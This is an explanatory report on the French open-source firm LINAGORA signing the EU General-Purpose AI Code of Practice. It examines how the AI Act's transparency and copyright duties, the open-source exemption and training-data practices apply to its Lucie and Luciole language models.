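# LINAGORA's signing of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

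## What did LINAGORA sign, and when?

LINAGORA has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for developers of AI models. The French company has worked since 2000 in open-source software, which anyone may read, change and reuse, and it leads OpenLLM-France, a community that builds open language models. It is a far smaller developer than Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have also signed the Code, and it works partly with public money. Since September 2024, the French public investment bank Bpifrance has financed a two-year research project that grew out of OpenLLM-France. LINAGORA's eight partners in the project include the atomic energy commission CEA, the supercomputing centre IDRIS and the Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne.

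The company's best-known model is Lucie-7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). LINAGORA and OpenLLM-France released it in January 2025 and published its weights (the final parameter values), training data and code. That same month, LINAGORA opened a public chatbot that ran on Lucie, then withdrew it within days, after users mocked its errors. A family of open models called Luciole has followed.

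### The duties behind the Code

The Code helps providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The European Commission's indicative test is whether a model can generate language, images or video and was trained using more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing work). A provider is anyone that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Khayat (2026) explains in *AI Act* that this applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, so the law still covers LINAGORA even though it gives Lucie away.

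Article 53 of the Act sets out the basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation on its model and supply it to the authorities on request. It must also give firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Qualifying open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but their providers must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

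Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The law presumes such risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. Lucie-7B is far below that threshold. Engineers usually estimate training compute at about six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of training text. By that rule, a model of Lucie's size would need some 250 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and Lucie-7B was trained on about three trillion.

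### Who wrote the Code, and what is in it

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, with input from more than 1,000 model providers, smaller firms, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the original deadline, as Agence Europe noted in *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. Providers then had just over three weeks before the duties began.

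The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model and correspond to Article 53 of the AI Act. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which also lists the signatories, describes this chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers.

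*Presentado el código de buenas prácticas con respecto a la inteligencia artificial* (2025), a summary by the Basque government's office in Brussels, the Delegación de Euskadi para la Unión Europea, describes each measure. Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard Model Documentation Form and keeps it up to date. It also publishes contact details so that firms building on the model and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, can ask for information. It must also check the quality of its records and protect them against unintended changes.

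The copyright chapter has five measures. A signatory writes a copyright policy and puts it into practice. Its web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, must not bypass technical barriers such as paywalls, and they must obey rights reservations, which rightsholders use to opt out of text and data mining. The signatory also takes steps against output that infringes copyright and names a contact point where rightsholders can complain.

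The safety chapter is much longer, with ten commitments. The first is to write a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks. A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable must stop offering the model or limit its availability until the signatory has dealt with those risks.

No chapter of the code covers the public summary of training content, so signing does not help a provider produce one. The Act requires the summary whether or not the provider signs.

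### The timetable

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Under the timetable the European Commission gave when it released the Code, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026 for new models and on 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by 2 August 2025. Lucie-7B came out in January 2025, so the later date applies to it. If LINAGORA placed any Luciole model on the market after 2 August 2025, the AI Office can already enforce the rules for that model.

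The EU revised the AI Act in 2026, chiefly to allow more time for the rules on high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the duties for general-purpose models. In September 2026 the European Commission still gave Article 53 as the basis for the code's first two chapters and Article 55 for the third, as it had in August 2025. This suggests that the revision did not change the substance of the general-purpose duties.

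### The date of signature

On 17 July 2025, the AI Office called for signatures and promised to publish a list of signatories on 1 August (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). The list came out on 1 August, and Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories for Euronews that day.

LINAGORA does not seem to have been one of them. The Commission publishes the names of signatories but not the dates they signed, so the only way to date LINAGORA's signature is to compare copies of the web page from different days.

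| Date of the copy | Names on the list | LINAGORA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | absent |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | present |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | present |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | present |

LINAGORA was not on the European Commission's list of signatories of 4 August 2025. The Commission had added it by 17 April 2026, along with the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The list later shrank, but LINAGORA was still on it in the version of 1 August 2026 and in the one from September.

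So the Commission added the name between 4 August 2025 and 17 April 2026. The Delegación de Euskadi para la Unión Europea still counted 26 signatories on 1 September 2025, but this is weak evidence that the listing came in September or later, because the delegation may have repeated the figure from the first announcement.

LINAGORA may have signed before it was listed. The European Commission cautions on the same page that some signatories may not appear immediately, because it adds names as it confirms them. The copy of 4 August was made only three days after the first list, so LINAGORA may have already sent in its form in late July and been waiting for confirmation. A wait of many months would be harder to explain. It is safest to say that LINAGORA signed between July 2025 and 17 April 2026.

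In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025 but set no deadline, so signing later broke no rule. A late signature would also have had little consequence for Lucie-7B, since the AI Office cannot enforce the rules on that model until August 2027.

### Which chapters the signature covers

A provider can sign only some of the chapters. The Commission's page notes this for one company, Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. The page has no such note for LINAGORA, so a reader might conclude that it signed all three.

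The case of Aleph Alpha, a German developer, is evidence against that reading. Three days before the first list came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that the company would endorse the transparency and copyright chapters but not the systemic risk chapter. The Commission has listed Aleph Alpha without a note ever since. The company may have changed its mind in those three days, but more likely the Commission does not add a note when a provider skips a chapter that does not apply to it.

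LINAGORA is in the same position. Providers that neither develop a model with systemic risk nor intend to may still sign the safety chapter, and the European Commission then expects them to specify which of their models they will apply it to. The public list does not include that information, so LINAGORA's choice on the safety chapter is not public. Its listing without a note suggests that it signed the transparency and copyright chapters, since the Commission added a note for the one company that did not.

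### What signing changes

To sign the Code, a provider sends the AI Office a form signed by someone with the authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive. According to the European Commission's invitation, providers who sign "signal their intent to adhere" to the Code. The signature is therefore a promise about future conduct, and the AI Office does not have to inspect a model before accepting it.

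Signing gives the provider a recognised way to show that it meets its duties. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of representatives of the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. A signatory can point to the Code's measures instead of devising and defending its own, but only for the chapters it has signed.

Signing also changes how LINAGORA is supervised, because the European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. The AI Office would begin by asking LINAGORA for its completed documentation form or its copyright policy, instead of having to start from the general wording of Article 53.

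If a signatory has not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will not necessarily treat the commitments as broken. It will assume good faith and offer to help. The Commission explained that it had only recently published the Code and that some work, such as putting cybersecurity measures in place, takes time. This justification weakens as the months pass.

A signatory may withdraw at any time. A signature does not carry over automatically to later versions of the Code. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text.

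Providers that don't sign the Code have the same duties under the Act, but showing that they meet them is less convenient. They must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the law. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code, so even a company that rejects the Code may have to work through it line by line. The Commission says non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models for evaluation, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The AI Office's enforcement powers are only a few months old.

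Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that companies on the list could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The fines come from the AI Act, since the Code has no penalties of its own (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). A signatory that falls short of a commitment therefore faces a fine only if it has also breached the Act.

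Lawyers differ somewhat on the benefit of signing. Khayat writes that adherence should give providers a "presumption of compliance". The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance and brings no legal certainty. The text of the Act supports the second reading. Article 53 lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but reserves the presumption of conformity for those that follow a European harmonised standard, a formal technical specification that the EU's standards bodies draw up.

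LINAGORA's place on the list of signatories does not prove that Lucie complies with the AI Act, or even that the company has carried out each measure in the Code. A customer that builds a recruitment tool or a medical service on Lucie must itself meet the Act's requirements for that system, and cannot use LINAGORA's signature as a defence.

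## Which of the transparency duties apply to an open model such as Lucie?

Few of them apply. Lucie-7B is just large enough to count as a general-purpose AI model, but the AI Act's open-source exemption very probably releases LINAGORA from the documentation duties that the Code's transparency chapter covers. The company must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It has until August 2027 to do this for Lucie, but these duties already apply to most of the newer Luciole models.

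### Is Lucie a general-purpose model?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the engineers' rule of thumb for training compute as a formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six stands for about two operations per parameter when the model predicts a token, and about four more when the training process works out how to correct the parameters. For Lucie-7B, which its developers trained on about 3.1 trillion tokens, this gives:

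6 × (6.7 × 10⁹) × (3.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP

Lucie's training compute, estimated at 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, is a quarter above the Commission's indicator of 10²³ and one-eightieth of the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be about 0.9 × 10²³, below the indicator. But LINAGORA knows its parameter and token counts well, so the real error should be smaller.

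The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. On the Lucie-7B model card (the page that describes a model to its users), OpenLLM France reports about 550,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. In a worked example for another model, the Commission assumed that such chips ran at half their peak speed. The same assumption would give Lucie almost 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly eight times the first estimate. That is surely too high, because the first estimate implies that the chips achieved only about 6% of their peak speed. Both methods still put Lucie above 10²³ FLOP.

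The same formula gives these results for the Luciole family:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10²³ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B | 6.7 billion | 3.1 trillion | 1.25 × 10²³ | yes |
| Luciole-1B | 1.3 billion | 5.05 trillion | 0.39 × 10²³ | no |
| Luciole-8B | 8.08 billion | 5.1 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | yes |
| Luciole-23B | 23 billion | 5 trillion | 6.9 × 10²³ | yes |

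The figures for the two smaller Luciole models come from OpenLLM France's *Model Card for Luciole-1B-Base* and *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base*. Those for the largest, the 23B model, come from LINAGORA slides that inno3 (2026) published. The result for Luciole-8B is rougher than the others because the formula is for standard transformer models, and Luciole-8B combines a transformer with another design, Mamba. According to the slides, LINAGORA trained the 23B model with low-precision arithmetic, but this doesn't reduce the total because the Commission counts low-precision operations the same as any others. Even the 23B model's total is about one-fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold.

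Luciole-1B is probably outside the rules because its compute is well below the indicator, but this isn't certain. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage without binding force) treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general, and the European Commission says a model below the indicator can "exceptionally" still qualify if it is capable enough.

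LINAGORA might argue that Lucie falls outside these duties too, because the Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity" and exempts those developed solely for scientific research. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, whose platform hosts Lucie, calls the limits of commercial activity "a somewhat open question". It suggests that sharing a model under an open licence, without making money from it, may not be enough to count as commercial activity. That argument is weaker for LINAGORA than it would be for a university, because LINAGORA sells services and hosted deployments around its models. LINAGORA also describes Lucie and its successors as compliant with the AI Act in the slides from inno3, which suggests it thinks the Act covers them.

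Because OpenLLM-France is a consortium, it is also unclear who the provider is. The Commission thinks the provider is usually the coordinator, though it decides case by case. LINAGORA leads the project and its staff built the Luciole models, so it is the most likely candidate.

### What the open-source exemption requires

Article 53(2) of the Act sets the conditions for the exemption, and the Commission explains in its guidelines how it interprets those conditions. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind the courts.

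The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. A qualifying licence may require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on comparable terms. The European Commission also allows narrow restrictions on dangerous uses if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups of users.

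The provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and usage. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. The provider does not have to publish the training data or code.

Finally, the provider must not monetise the model, which the Commission interprets broadly. Charging for commercial use while leaving academic use free counts as monetisation, and so does making users buy support before they can get the model. A provider also loses the exemption if it offers its model only on its own platform and charges for access or shows paid advertising there. The same applies if it collects users' personal data as a condition of access, unless it needs the data purely for security. The provider may sell optional services or a premium version with extra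 features, as long as the model itself stays free and usable without them.

A provider that meets all these conditions, and whose model does not pose systemic risk, does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for firms that build on the model. It is also exempt from appointing a representative in the EU, a duty that would not apply to a French company anyway.

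The copyright policy and the training-data summary are still required, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* also makes clear. The Commission reasons that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. Many developers of "open" models release the weights and little else. The Commission's reasoning applies less to Lucie, but the law makes no further allowance for developers who also publish their data.

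### Does LINAGORA qualify?

Lucie meets the exemption's licence condition. LINAGORA releases the weights of Lucie-7B and the Luciole models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the user keeps the copyright notices. Lorré notes in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie training dataset*, a summary of a talk he gave for LINAGORA, that the code for training Lucie and preparing its data is under AGPL v3. This licence is stricter, since anyone who offers a modified version of the code as an online service must share the changes, but the exemption does not depend on the training code.

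Monetisation is harder to assess because LINAGORA earns money from work around its models. The answer depends on whether a customer can avoid paying. Anyone can download Lucie from Hugging Face and run it without a contract with LINAGORA, so support, customisation and hosting are optional extras of the kind the Commission permits. The Bpifrance grant should not matter either, because it is not a charge to users.

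LINAGORA's commercial activity can therefore bring it under the Act without counting as the kind of monetisation that would remove the exemption. The company would lose the exemption for any model it offered only through a paid service, or under a licence that reserved commercial use for paying customers.

### The transparency chapter's carve-out

The transparency chapter has one commitment with three measures, which cover the Model Documentation Form, requests for information and the quality of records. A signatory can use another format instead of the Form, and keeps each version of its records until ten years after it placed the model on the market. It normally has 14 days to answer a request from a firm that builds on its model, while the AI Office sets the deadline for its own requests.

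The commitment in the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) ends by stating that its measures "do not apply" to providers of open-source models that meet the conditions of Article 53(2), unless the model poses systemic risk. So if Lucie and Luciole qualify, the measures do not bind LINAGORA for these models, even though it signed the chapter. In that case, LINAGORA has not promised to fill in the Form for Lucie, and the AI Office could not treat a missing Form as a broken commitment.

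### How Lucie's published record compares with the Form

Even so, LINAGORA has already published much of what the Form covers. The table lists some of the main fields alongside the public information on Lucie-7B.

| Subject | What goes in the Form | Public information on Lucie-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Licence and distribution | type of licence, channels, other assets released | Apache 2.0; weights, data and code available online |
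| Architecture | a general description, about 20 words | same architecture as Meta's Llama 3.1, with detailed settings |
| Size | parameters, to two significant figures | 6,706,958,336 parameters |
| Training data | type, origin, amount, selection and filtering | composition by source and language, and the dataset itself |
| Training time | days elapsed and chip-days | 512 H100 chips; 500,000 or 550,000 chip-hours |
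| Energy for training | megawatt-hours | 12.85 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent |
| Compute in use | operations needed for a benchmark task | no figure apparent |

The clearest gaps concern energy, and LINAGORA should be able to fill them quickly. It gives the carbon footprint of the training rather than the energy used. The footprint also depends on the electricity supply, and French electricity is low in carbon. The European Commission allows signatories to estimate energy from computing resources. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 GPU-hours would use at most 350 megawatt-hours, excluding cooling and the rest of the machine. LINAGORA would need a new measurement for the compute used to run the model, such as the number of operations needed to generate 100,000 tokens on stated hardware.

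The Luciole-8B card has similar gaps. OpenLLM France gives the number of parameters, the share of each language, the settings for each phase of training and the chip-hours, but no total in FLOP, no energy figure and no release date. The card also divides the main training inconsistently, into phases of 3.5, 1 and 0.5 trillion tokens in one place and 3, 1.5 and 0.5 trillion in another. Both add up to 5 trillion, so the compute estimate stands, but the chapter's quality checks should catch such slips. The difference between the two figures for Lucie's chip-hours would not show up in the Form, which requires chip-days to only one significant figure, because both round to 20,000 chip-days.

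A stated FLOP total would be useful to other developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Lucie, that threshold is about 4 × 10²² FLOP, or further training on roughly a trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, but a firm planning something larger needs the original figure to work out whether it would become a provider.

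A signatory gives firms that build on its model only some of the Form's fields, and the AI Office sees the rest only if it asks and can show that it needs them. The energy and compute figures, for example, go only to the authorities. A closed developer could complete every field without the public seeing any of it, whereas anyone can read LINAGORA's account of how it trained Lucie.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Lucie* page, an outside assessment from a project with funding from the Dutch Research Council, broadly supports the claim of openness. It reports published weights, well-documented training code, a detailed model card and an approved open-source licence. It also reports that the developers described almost all the datasets in detail but did not share some of the data, including part of what went into the version tuned to follow instructions. LINAGORA's slides describe the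 new models as "still 100% open", which is a slight exaggeration for Lucie. The missing data do not threaten the exemption, which does not depend on publishing data, but they make the training-data summary more useful because readers cannot inspect everything themselves.

### The training-data summary

The Act requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed", and providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission intends the template as a common minimum, so that readers can find the same information for every model. The template sorts training data by origin, including web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data and synthetic data.

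Publishing a dataset does not replace the summary, because someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on newspaper websites should not have to search trillions of tokens. But a developer that has catalogued and released its data has already done most of the work needed for the summary.

LINAGORA's project has published a summary for Luciole. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin finds and grades these summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the one for "Luciole Base" an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, received the same grades. Only the French developer Pleias did better, with an A+ in both categories for two of its models. The lab grades each section of a summary separately, which suggests that the Luciole summary follows the Commission's template.

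LINAGORA and its partners have also released a version of Luciole-8B that can hold a conversation. OpenLLM France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1* describes three further rounds of training, on data about mathematics, science, coding and general chat. The Commission regards later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so LINAGORA may have to add this data to the summary if it covers only the base models.

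### When the duties apply

LINAGORA has until August 2027 to bring Lucie-7B into compliance, but it will not have to retrain the model to correct past practice where retraining is impossible. It can leave out information about the training data that is missing or would take disproportionate effort to recover, as long as it discloses and explains the omission.

Luciole gets no such delay, since nothing suggests a release before August 2025. LINAGORA presented the models as new in January 2026. In February, OpenLLM France's *Lucie LLM* page on Hugging Face showed no Luciole collection, but by June OpenLLM France listed the 1B and 23B base models there. These two most likely came out between February and June 2026. The card for the 8B model compares it with a model from December 2025, so the card must date from after that, and the 8B model most likely came out some time in 2026.

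The copyright policy and the summary for Luciole-8B and Luciole-23B were therefore due as soon as LINAGORA put the models on the market. The Commission can now fine a provider without them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How much does the chapter add?

LINAGORA's signature arguably adds almost nothing to its transparency, because the Code's transparency measures do not apply to its current models and it had published most of the information before signing. Hugging Face says more generally that the duties from which open-source developers are exempt would be "redundant or impractical" for models they share openly. A firm that wants to know how Lucie works can read the code instead of writing to LINAGORA and waiting up to 14 days.

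The case for the chapter is that it would make the published information on Lucie easier to use. That information is spread over a model card, a dataset page, a code repository and a technical paper, which do not always match. A company building a product on Lucie could work more easily from one dated document with the same fields as competing models' documents. Web pages also change or disappear, while the Code requires signatories to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years. LINAGORA would get these benefits only if it followed the measures voluntarily, and there is no public sign that it has completed a Form for Lucie or Luciole.

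For now, the first view is closer to the truth. The chapter would matter more if LINAGORA offered a future model only through a paid platform. That model would not qualify for the exemption, so all three measures would apply to it from its release for as long as LINAGORA remained a signatory.

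## How do Lucie's data practices measure up to the copyright chapter?

The copyright chapter matters more to LINAGORA than the transparency chapter, because the open-source exemption does not remove the duty to have a copyright policy. LINAGORA did more to filter web pages for Lucie than the chapter's crawling measures require. There is much less public evidence that it has a written copyright policy, warns users about infringement or provides a channel for complaints.

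LINAGORA assembled Lucie's data before the Code existed, so any gap between the data and the Code's copyright chapter is work the company still had to do when it signed, not a breach of the Code.

### Text and data mining

Training a language model involves copying text, and copyright normally lets authors control copying. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 4 allows anyone, including companies, to copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the right to mine them.

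For works on the open web, a rightsholder can make this rights reservation in machine-readable form, usually with robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may not collect. This method is crude, because a publisher that wants search engines to find its pages but doesn't want AI developers to train on them has to bar each AI crawler by name.

Article 3 of the directive has a separate exception for research organisations, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. Some of LINAGORA's partners are research bodies, but LINAGORA is a company and releases Lucie for commercial use, so Article 4 is the safer basis. The AI Act also points providers to Article 4 by requiring their copyright policies to cover how they identify and respect opt-outs.

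### A written policy

Under the chapter's first measure, a signatory sets out its copyright policy in a single document, keeps it up to date and makes particular people responsible for it. The chapter encourages signatories to publish a summary of the policy but does not oblige them to.

On its website, OpenLLM France commits to "respect for intellectual property, in full compliance with European directives", and accepts that this may make its models perform less well. This is a statement of principle, and the page has no copyright policy. LINAGORA may well have an internal one, which would be enough for this measure.

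### Lawful access

Under the second measure, signatories must keep their crawlers from bypassing paywalls and similar technical barriers, and from visiting websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The EU is to publish links to the relevant national lists.

These commitments apply to signatories that "use web-crawlers or have such web-crawlers used on their behalf". On a plain reading, the commitments do not cover most of Lucie's web text. Web text makes up about 1,716 billion of the 2,315 billion tokens (74%) in the raw dataset, according to Lorré and his co-authors. Most of it comes from datasets that other organisations compiled from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Common Crawl collects pages for anyone who wants them, so it is hard to say that it crawled on LINAGORA's behalf.

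According to the chapter, its commitments do not change how copyright law applies to content that third parties crawled and a signatory then used, "in particular with regard to rights reservations". The AI Act also requires developers to have a policy for respecting these reservations, with no exception for data crawled by others. A developer that uses such data must therefore still respect opt-outs, even if it has not breached this part of the Code.

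There is no public sign that LINAGORA checked the web pages in Lucie's training data against lists of piracy sites. *OpenLLM France* (Hunter, 2025), a set of LINAGORA slides published by inno3, mentions blacklists only as a tool against toxic content.

### Opt-outs on the web

The third measure bears most directly on how developers collect data. A signatory's crawlers must follow robots.txt. They must also follow other machine-readable opt-outs, such as tags in a file's metadata, if a standards body has adopted them or if they are state of the art and widely used. The signatory publishes information about its crawlers and gives rightsholders a way to receive automatic updates.

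LINAGORA did not run its own crawler, so it filtered the datasets after they had been collected. The team checked the July 2024 robots.txt files of the websites in its data. It then removed web addresses that had no such file or whose file barred CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler.

LINAGORA's filtering was stricter than the Code in two respects. The technical standard that the chapter cites allows a crawler to treat a site without a robots.txt file as open, but LINAGORA discarded pages from such sites. It also applied the robots.txt rules in place in July 2024 to pages that Common Crawl had collected earlier. A newspaper that allowed CCBot for years and then blocked it in early 2024 should therefore be absent from Lucie's data, even though the original crawl respected its wishes at the time.

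The filter also has gaps. It depends on a single crawler's name, so it would miss a publisher that blocked OpenAI's or Google's AI crawlers but not CCBot. It would also miss a reservation made only in a publisher's terms of use or page metadata. Whether a sentence in the terms of use counts as machine-readable is a disputed legal question, but the measure clearly covers metadata. If another site reposts an article, the filter goes by that site's robots.txt file, not the original publisher's. Hunter herself calls robots.txt filtering "imperfect".

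The dataset does not reflect opt-outs made after July 2024. Many publishers have tightened their rules as AI companies have grown, and a site that barred CCBot that autumn would still be included. The chapter requires crawlers to follow the opt-outs in place when they crawl, and LINAGORA had already gone further by applying later rules to older pages. A developer probably could not keep applying new opt-outs indefinitely, because removing a single website from a trained model takes great effort.

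LINAGORA can, however, edit the published dataset. OpenLLM France last updated it on 27 May 2025, before the Code came out, and nothing suggests that the team has repeated the robots.txt check. A developer that downloads the data today makes a new copy for a new purpose, and would be wise to check current opt-outs itself because LINAGORA's check is more than two years old.

### The YouTube subtitles

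LINAGORA collected some of the material itself. In 2022, it and a partner gathered subtitles from YouTube videos, which later went into Lucie's training data. If the company did this crawling now, the Code's second and third measures would apply in full.

The person who uploads a video to YouTube can choose a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse it with credit. If the uploader owned the rights, this would deal with most of the copyright question, but it would not settle whether YouTube allowed the collection. YouTube's terms restrict automated access, but the Code's second measure prohibits only getting round technical barriers, which breaking a website's terms does not necessarily involve. Whether LINAGORA's collection breached that measure would depend on which tool it used and what barriers YouTube had in place.

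### Books, journals and restricted licences

The crawling measures do not cover the other quarter of the dataset, which includes books, newspapers, parliamentary records and computer code. LINAGORA needed a licence or the mining exception to use these works, unless their copyright had expired.

The team filtered books by the author's date of death, which is a sensible test because copyright in the EU generally lasts for 70 years after the author dies. But this filter can still let protected text through. A modern translation of an old novel has its own copyright, which depends on when the translator died, and France gives extra years of protection to authors who died in its service.

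Persée, a French collection of digitised scholarly journals, is the clearest failure. It supplied 5.75 billion tokens, which is only about 0.2% of the dataset but equivalent to nearly 40,000 books at 150,000 tokens each. Training had already begun when the team discovered that the collection contained copyrighted material. The team then left Persée out of the published dataset and described its contents instead, but the model had already been trained on the text. The team had also used Persée to build Lucie's tokenizer, the program that splits text into word fragments. That matters less, because a tokenizer stores only the fragments, not whole passages.

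Training on Persée may have been lawful. The mining exception exists for copyrighted works, and it would cover these articles if LINAGORA had lawful access and nobody had reserved the rights. But the episode does show a weakness in the company's checks, since it should have known the copyright status of a collection before training on it. The Code's first measure requires a written copyright policy with a named person in charge, which is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

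Lucie's data also includes collections under licences that forbid commercial use, although the model's own licence allows it. If the mining exception covers the training, LINAGORA did not need those licences to train the model, so their restriction does not apply to that step. A rightsholder could reply that a non-commercial licence itself reserves the right to commercial mining. That argument seems weak, since such licences generally do not limit legal exceptions, but customers selling products built on Lucie have some reason to care whether it is right. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with Hunter's own definition of "truly open source" AI, which includes training data under an open licence.

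Some public descriptions of Lucie oversimplify this. GENCI, the French agency that provides supercomputing time for research, writes that the dataset contains only documents that are open access or under an open licence, apart from one collection that the team could not redistribute. This can be true of the web pages only if "open access" means that anyone can read them, because most web pages are under copyright and their authors have never licensed them for reuse.

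### Infringing output

Under the fourth measure, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against the model reproducing protected training text in an infringing way, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. An open-source provider can't easily add such a prohibition without making its licence less open, so the chapter lets it warn users in the model's documentation instead.

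Safeguards are difficult for anyone who publishes weights. A company that runs its own chatbot can compare each answer with a database of protected text and block a match, but a user who has downloaded Lucie can leave such a filter out. The publisher therefore has to act before release, mainly by removing duplicates from the training data, because models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated many times. Hunter lists deduplication among LINAGORA's steps for improving the quality of web data, and it should also reduce memorisation. But Lucie trained on about 3 trillion tokens drawn from 2.3 trillion unique ones, so some text was still repeated during training.

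Luciole-8B's small size slightly reduces the risk that it will reproduce passages from its training data. On the card for the conversational version, OpenLLM France says that the model's size limits how much information it can memorise. The remark is about wrong answers, but a model that retains fewer facts will usually retain fewer whole passages too. Luciole-23B can retain more of both.

The cards for Luciole-8B-Base and its conversational version have no warning against copyright-infringing use. On the base model's card, OpenLLM France warns only about bias and offensive content, and recommends further training to reduce them. Unless LINAGORA has put the copyright warning in other documentation for the models, it has not carried out its commitment to warn users. This is the clearest shortfall in the public record and the easiest to fix, since the warning would take one sentence.

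### Complaints

The fifth measure requires signatories to make their contact point and complaints procedure for rightsholders easy to find. They must also handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.

The Luciole cards give a general email address for the project, and the OpenLLM France website has a contact form. Neither mentions copyright complaints, and no dedicated channel for them has been found. A publisher could presumably write to the general address and get an answer, but that falls short of a complaints mechanism. The end of the project's public funding, which Hunter gives as August 2026, is also a practical concern because LINAGORA's duty to answer rightsholders continues for as long as it remains a signatory and offers the models.

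### Publishing the data

The lack of a complaints channel stands out because LINAGORA has made it unusually easy for copyright holders to find grounds for complaint. OpenLLM France's *Lucie-Training-Dataset* page divides the data into 108 subsets that anyone can browse, including 673,000 rows of parliamentary amendments. OpenLLM France says it republishes the data in the format it used for training so that others can audit its models. A novelist who suspects that Lucie was trained on her book can search the data for a sentence from it. With a closed model, she would have to rely on the developer's training-data summary or on getting the model to reproduce the text.

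Article 4 of the directive allows copying texts for analysis, but not publishing the copies online. To publish them, LINAGORA needs a licence, an expired copyright or some other legal ground. An open licence on a collection of web pages does not provide that ground, because the people who compiled the collection cannot license articles they don't own.

LINAGORA showed that it understands the distinction when it withheld the Persée journals after learning that they contained protected work. The same reasoning applies to much of the web text, which it published. LINAGORA may have thought the cases were different because Persée has an identifiable publisher, or because the web datasets were already public, but a court might not find these practical reasons sufficient.

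The copyright chapter has no measure on releasing datasets, and it states that following the Code "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law. By publishing its dataset, LINAGORA took on more legal risk than a closed developer would have by copying the same pages and keeping them private. LINAGORA's approach is probably still better for rightsholders as a group, because they can object only to uses they know about, though an individual author whose work is now in a public download may reasonably disagree.

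### What changed with Luciole

LINAGORA seems to have kept the same basic method for its newer models. The hosting company Featherless says in *OpenLLM-France/luciole-ablation-1B-en0.99-fr0.01* (2026) that the developers of this small experimental model processed its web data with "retrospective robots.txt rules". LINAGORA built the model to study the balance between French and English, so this is only indirect evidence about the main Luciole models. It is consistent with Hunter's slides, which describe retroactive filtering as a requirement.

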